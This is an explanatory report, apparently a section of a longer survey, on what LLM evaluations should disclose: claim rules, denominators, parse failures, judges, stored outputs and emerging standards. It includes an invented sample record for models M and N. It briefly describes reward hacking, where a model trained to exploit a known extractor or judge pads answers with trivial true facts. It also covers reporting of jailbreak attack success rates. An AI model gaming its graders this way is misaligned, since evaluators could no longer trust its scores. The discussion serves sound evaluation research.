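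| Claim selection | Rules for opinions, ambiguous sentences, irrelevant claims and repeats | These rules set the denominator |
| Claim counts | Claims per reply for each model, and the number of replies with none | High precision may come from very few claims |
| Parser | Runnable code and its version | A name such as "strict" doesn't identify a rule |
| Parse failures | Counts for each model and condition, split into empty, cut off, declined and unreadable | Failures in one model or condition can reorder the results |
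| Denominator | The treatment of failures, refusals, replies without claims and missing verdicts | Two reasonable rules can rank two models differently |
| Judge | Model and version, prompt, settings, the text it receives, the rule that turns its reply into a label, and its error rates on each model | A judge can make more mistakes on one model's replies |
| Raw outputs | Replies, claims, evidence and verdicts in full | Others can re-score them without running the model again |

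Reporting the denominator also matters for scores outside these tests. *Every Eval Ever* gives the example of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Papers often use the same name whether they average the prediction error over tokens or over words, but with the same total error, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word.

A standard report would also need to give the name and version of the evaluation software. *Every Eval Ever* notes that published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8, and that the gap came from different evaluation packages.

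Raw outputs can reveal faults that a list of settings would not. When the same researchers reran Pythia models on a reasoning test, the models wrote answers and scored low, but above zero. In the official record, the scores were exactly zero and the stored replies were empty. A reader who saw only the average would have concluded that the models were bad at the test.

### Further fields for factuality, honesty and safety

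A report of a factuality score should include the evidence source and its date. If the pipeline searches the web, the evaluator should save the results along with the queries, since the same query may return different pages a month later. The report should also state whether the score is an average over replies or is computed from all claims pooled together. For F1@K, it should give the value of K and how the evaluator chose it.

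The most important thing to report for a hint test is whether mentioning the hint counts as an admission or the model must say it relied on the hint. The report should also state whether the detector searched the reasoning or the final answer, and how much of a long trace it received. It should give the number of switches to the hinted answer for each model and kind of hint, the number of cases where the answer with or without the hint failed to parse, and how often answers change without any hint.

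Reports on other honesty tests need less detail. A report of a TruthfulQA score should include the form of the test (option probabilities, a choice of letter or a written answer) and a separate count of replies such as "I don't know".

A report of an attack success rate should state how many attempts each request gets, whether one success is enough, and which safeguards were active. It should also state whether the judge's input contained the disguised request or the plain one, whether it included the model's reasoning, and at what length it was cut. Finally, it should give the number of missing verdicts for each attack and explain why the evaluator left out any attacks.

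### Standards in late 2026

Several groups have published formats or guidance that cover some of these fields. A record in *Every Eval Ever* must identify the source of the result, the evaluation software, the model, the dataset, the metric and the score. Generation settings and individual replies are optional, so that older results with missing details can still be included.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in model reports, also called system cards, which developers publish with new models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives advice to outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

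The table compares the main fields of each, using STREAM's summary checklist.

| Field | Pipeline card | *Every Eval Ever* | STREAM | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Exact text | Optional | One example item; elicitation methods | Prompt templates |
| Chat template | Yes | Optional, as formatted input | Not listed | Named as a possible fault |
| Token limit and stop sequences | Yes | Optional | Not listed | Inference settings in general |
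| Segmentation and claim rules | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Parser | Runnable code | Extraction method, in the optional file of replies | Scoring method | Scoring settings and code version |
| Parse failures | Yes | Optional error note for each item | Not listed | Categories of failure |
| Denominator rule | Yes | Not listed | Number of items | Aggregation method |
| Judge | Prompt and settings | Optional | Model, changes to it and grading process | Full logs of its verdicts |
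| Check of the judge against people | Not listed | Not listed | Whether anyone did one | Yes, on a representative sample |
| Raw outputs | Yes, in each run's record | Optional | One example reply | Full logs |
| Uncertainty | Not listed | Optional | Yes, with the number of runs | Yes |

None of the four has a field for segmentation, claim selection or repeated claims. An evaluator could complete all of them for a FActScore result without telling readers which statements were counted in the denominator. The pipeline card comes closest, since its extraction part could include a claim extractor's prompt.

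The other gap is in scope. The International Network leaves out tests of safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it excludes most honesty and safety scores. McCaslin and colleagues cover only chemistry and biology, although they expect the checklist to be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

The documents also differ in who gets the information. STREAM is about what developers publish. The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs, which helps outside readers only if the evaluators share them.

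The International Network based its guidance partly on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced the draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network refers evaluators to a starter kit from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for more on choosing between judge models and rule-based graders. In July 2026, NIST released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems, with comments due by September 16.

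### What evaluators report now

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that displays evaluation results and shows which details are missing. They applied it to 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, from 93.9%.

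Both the developer and an outside group had reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outside groups' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained 0.0%. These figures count only settings recorded in the database, so the developers may have disclosed more elsewhere. For example, a temperature given in a paper's appendix counts as missing if nobody copied it into the database.

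*Every Eval Ever* reports much higher rates, with temperature and token limit each present 23% of the time, but these averages give each of 31 source formats equal weight, however many results it contributed. In the same paper, the weighting makes a large difference for another field, the service that ran the model, which is missing 73% of the time when every format counts equally and 98% when every result does.

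Reuel and colleagues also looked for disagreements between organizations that reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of 181 such groups of scores, the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so no comparison was possible.

Developers can also change a known test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The new version may well be a better test, but it needs a different grader, and its scores aren't comparable with those from the original. To see this, readers need the new item format and grading rule.

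### A sample record

This record describes an invented test of two invented models, M and N. A real record would include the exact name of each version and the full text of each prompt.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Short biographies of 1,000 people, version 1.0 |
| Run | Models M and N through their companies' APIs, September 3, 2026; script version 1.0.2 |
| Prompt | "Write a short biography of [name]." No system prompt or worked examples |
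| Chat template | The companies apply it and don't publish it |
| Generation | Temperature 0.7, limit of 1,024 tokens, no stop sequence, one reply per prompt; M hit the limit 3 times and N 5 times |
| Segmentation | Split at line breaks, then with a sentence splitter, version 3.2 |
| Extractor A | Prompt A-4 with eight examples; keeps every statement |
| Extractor B | Same model, prompt B-2 with eight examples; keeps only verifiable events and states |
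| Repeated claims | Remove exact repeats, keep paraphrases |
| Replies with claims | A: 900 for M, 1,000 for N. B: 880 for M, 1,000 for N |
| Claims | A: 27,000 for M, 24,000 for N. B: 15,840 for M, 16,000 for N |
| Replies without claims | 100 refusals by M; with B, also 20 of M's replies that made only general remarks |
| Evidence | Wikipedia copy of September 1, 2026, five passages per claim |
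| Judge | Judge model and version, prompt J-3, temperature 0; the parser reads "supported" or "unsupported" from the last line |
| Missing verdicts | On average 1.0% of a reply's claims, for both models and both extractors; these count as unsupported |
| Human check | 300 of A's claims per model, 240 of them supported. The judge accepted 226 of M's supported claims and 223 of N's, and rejected 52 and 51 of the 60 unsupported ones |
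| Averaging | Precision for each reply, then the mean over replies |
| Stored files | All prompts, replies, claims, passages and verdicts; 50 items are public |

The record then gives the scores under both extractors and under two denominator rules, one that leaves out replies without claims and one that scores them zero.

| Extractor | Replies without claims | M | N | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
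| A | Left out | 80.0% | 76.0% | M, by 4.0 points |
| A | Scored zero | 72.0% | 76.0% | N, by 4.0 points |
| B | Left out | 85.0% | 79.0% | M, by 6.0 points |
| B | Scored zero | 74.8% | 79.0% | N, by 4.2 points |

M's score ranges from 72.0% to 85.0%, and N's from 76.0% to 79.0%. The choice of extractor affects both scores but never which model ranks higher. Changing the denominator rule reverses the ranking with either extractor, because M declined a tenth of the requests and N declined none.

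Suppose the sampling error on each gap is at most 2.3 points. The missing verdicts could raise either score by at most 1 point, so the two together can't change which model leads in any row. The judge's errors are a bigger worry. With only 300 labelled claims per model, chance alone could shift the measured difference in those errors by about 4 points either way, which is as large as three of the four gaps. The record therefore doesn't justify naming a winner, and more human labels would be worth collecting first. It does show that M declines more often and that the two rules treat this very differently. Publishing only "M, 80.0%; N, 76.0%" would hide both the uncertainty and the effect of declining.

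### Disclosure, standardization and sensitivity analysis

People who call for better reporting often mean one of three things. Disclosure means publishing what the evaluator did. Standardization means all evaluators do it the same way. Sensitivity analysis means scoring the same models under several reasonable settings and reporting the range.

The stop sequence that cut off Qwen3.6's replies in RedSage-Bench shows how disclosure, standardization and sensitivity analysis differ. If the benchmark's documentation had disclosed the stop sequence, a user who knew that the model reasons before it answers could have predicted the empty replies. If every laboratory had used the same stop sequence, they would all have measured the same score of zero. A sensitivity analysis would have revealed the fault, but only if it included a run without the stop sequence and with enough tokens for the reasoning.

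Standardization removes differences between evaluators that disclosure would only explain. The International Network recommends always scoring every model with the same criteria and graders. Its advice on prompts and generation settings depends on the study's purpose. A study of how models respond to a particular prompt should keep that prompt fixed, but a study of each model's best performance may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak.

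Tuning prompts for each model creates a new risk that evaluators will keep adjusting them until the score looks right. The International Network therefore advises tuning on one part of the test and reporting results on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests looking first at two to five items, then using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and rejected.

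None of these remedies shows which pipeline is right. In the sample record, whether to leave out M's refusals or score them zero depends on what the score is for, and a wider range of tests wouldn't settle it.

### Cost

The most common objection to detailed reporting is the work involved. Reuel and colleagues largely accept this, noting that earlier documentation forms were a heavy burden to fill in and that few people used them. They respond by collecting the fields automatically. *Every Eval Ever* has converters that read the logs of three widely used evaluation packages, and most of the settings in the sample record would already be in a script or its log.

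Poor records also cost money, because other people have to repeat the runs. *Every Eval Ever* estimates that repeating the roughly 230,000 evaluations in its database would cost about $221,000 at mid-range prices (96 cents each), or $368,000 with a more expensive model. These estimates assume 1,000 questions per test and 20 tokens per answer, so they are far too low for reasoning models or tests that ask for biographies.

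Sensitivity analysis takes more work than disclosure. In the sample record, the second extractor produced 31,840 extra claims for the judge to check. Running it on a random fifth of the prompts would cut that to about 6,400 and still show whether the extractor makes a large difference, though with more sampling error.

The International Network leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first. Saving the exact prompts and raw replies seems the best first step, because a reply that the script discards cannot be recovered. Anyone can later use the saved text to compute parse failures, claim counts and other denominators.

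### Too many combinations

Berriche and colleagues' pipeline has nine settings. Even if each had only two options, there would be 512 combinations, more than any evaluator will run.

Most of those combinations don't need new outputs. The five prompt and inference settings affect what the model writes, but the other four affect only how its outputs are processed, so an evaluator can test all 16 combinations of those four on one stored set of outputs. Changing the five prompt and inference settings one at a time takes five extra runs.

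Changing one setting at a time can miss faults that involve two. In RedSage-Bench, for example, the stop sequence and low token limit may have caused a fault together. Evaluators can use parse failures and cut-off replies to decide which pairs of settings to test. If a model's replies are all complete and readable, its length limit is unlikely to matter much.

### Leaked questions

Publishing prompts and replies can put test questions into the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. This is a good reason to withhold some items, but most fields in the report, such as the stop sequence, the denominator rule and the count of parse failures, don't reveal questions or answers.

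NIST suggests publishing data for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest hidden. If even that is impossible, evaluators can still share their configurations and explain how they reviewed the transcripts. Berriche and colleagues' software exports total scores and pipeline settings to *Every Eval Ever* but withholds the individual questions. If details could help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing a statement from that body in the model report.

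A public subset can't replace counts for the whole test. If 1% of replies fail to parse, 50 randomly chosen items have a 61% chance of containing no failures.

### Gaming

A developer who knows the extractor and judge can train a model to exploit them. The factuality reward that favoured true but irrelevant statements shows that this risk is real. Keeping the settings secret is also risky, because an evaluator can then try many and publish only the most flattering result.

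PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that process images and text. This prevents memorized answers, but it wouldn't stop a model that has learned to pad every biography with trivial facts, because padding works on new questions too. A second extractor or judge that wasn't used in training offers better protection, and evaluators could publish its prompt after they have the results.

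### Freezing a poor convention

An early standard could lock in a bad rule. For example, FActScore's prompt repeats some details and not others, which would affect every score if all factuality tests had to use that prompt.

This is a stronger objection to standardization than to disclosure, because a field for repeated claims requires evaluators to state their rule but lets them choose it. Some choices have no technical answer. Berriche and colleagues point out that software can't decide whether a nearly right answer deserves partial credit, so they want evaluators to make such decisions explicit in the code.

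A long form can still pressure evaluators to fill in boxes just to complete it, and readers may assume that a complete form means a good test. McCaslin and colleagues state that their checklist addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. Reuel and colleagues show which fields are missing but give no grades or pass marks.

Standards can also change without making old results useless. McCaslin and colleagues call theirs version 1 and expect to revise it, and *Every Eval Ever* can add fields without rewriting older records. Stored outputs matter most for keeping old results useful, because if researchers agree on a better extractor in 2028, they could apply it to the saved biographies from M and N even if both companies had withdrawn the models by then.
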